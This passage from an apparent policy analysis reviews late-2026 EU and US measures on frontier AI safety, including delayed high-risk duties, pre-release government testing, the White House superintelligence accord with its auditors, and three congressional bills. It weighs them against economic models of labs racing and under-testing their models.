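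The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, its safety duties fall more heavily on developers of general models than on companies that adapt them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, that arrangement can't backfire. Developers might do less later, though, if they could use weak duties for adapters as an excuse.

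In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In Qi's model, a wait this short would neither rush the labs nor improve their models. The value of the wait depends on whether officials find flaws and labs fix them. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

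A licence could work as a minimum standard if labs knew what it required. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without that information, labs can't design their tests to meet the standard, and they have a reason to let a rival go first so they can learn what officials object to.

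The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the six companies that signed it on 29 September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #83* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Audits could help labs trust each other's promises, provided the auditors share their findings with rivals. But audits don't reduce the reward for speed, which is why Gan expects the Accord not to slow the race. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

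Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement is the nearest American equivalent of Qi's minimum standard, though its effect would depend on how strict the approval process was. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so labs could still race as long as their models weren't dangerous enough to block.

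The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, addresses more of the causes of under-testing. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check whether labs were keeping their promises. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to the shared speed rule that reduced danger the most in Gan's model. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is longer than developers typically keep a model in service.
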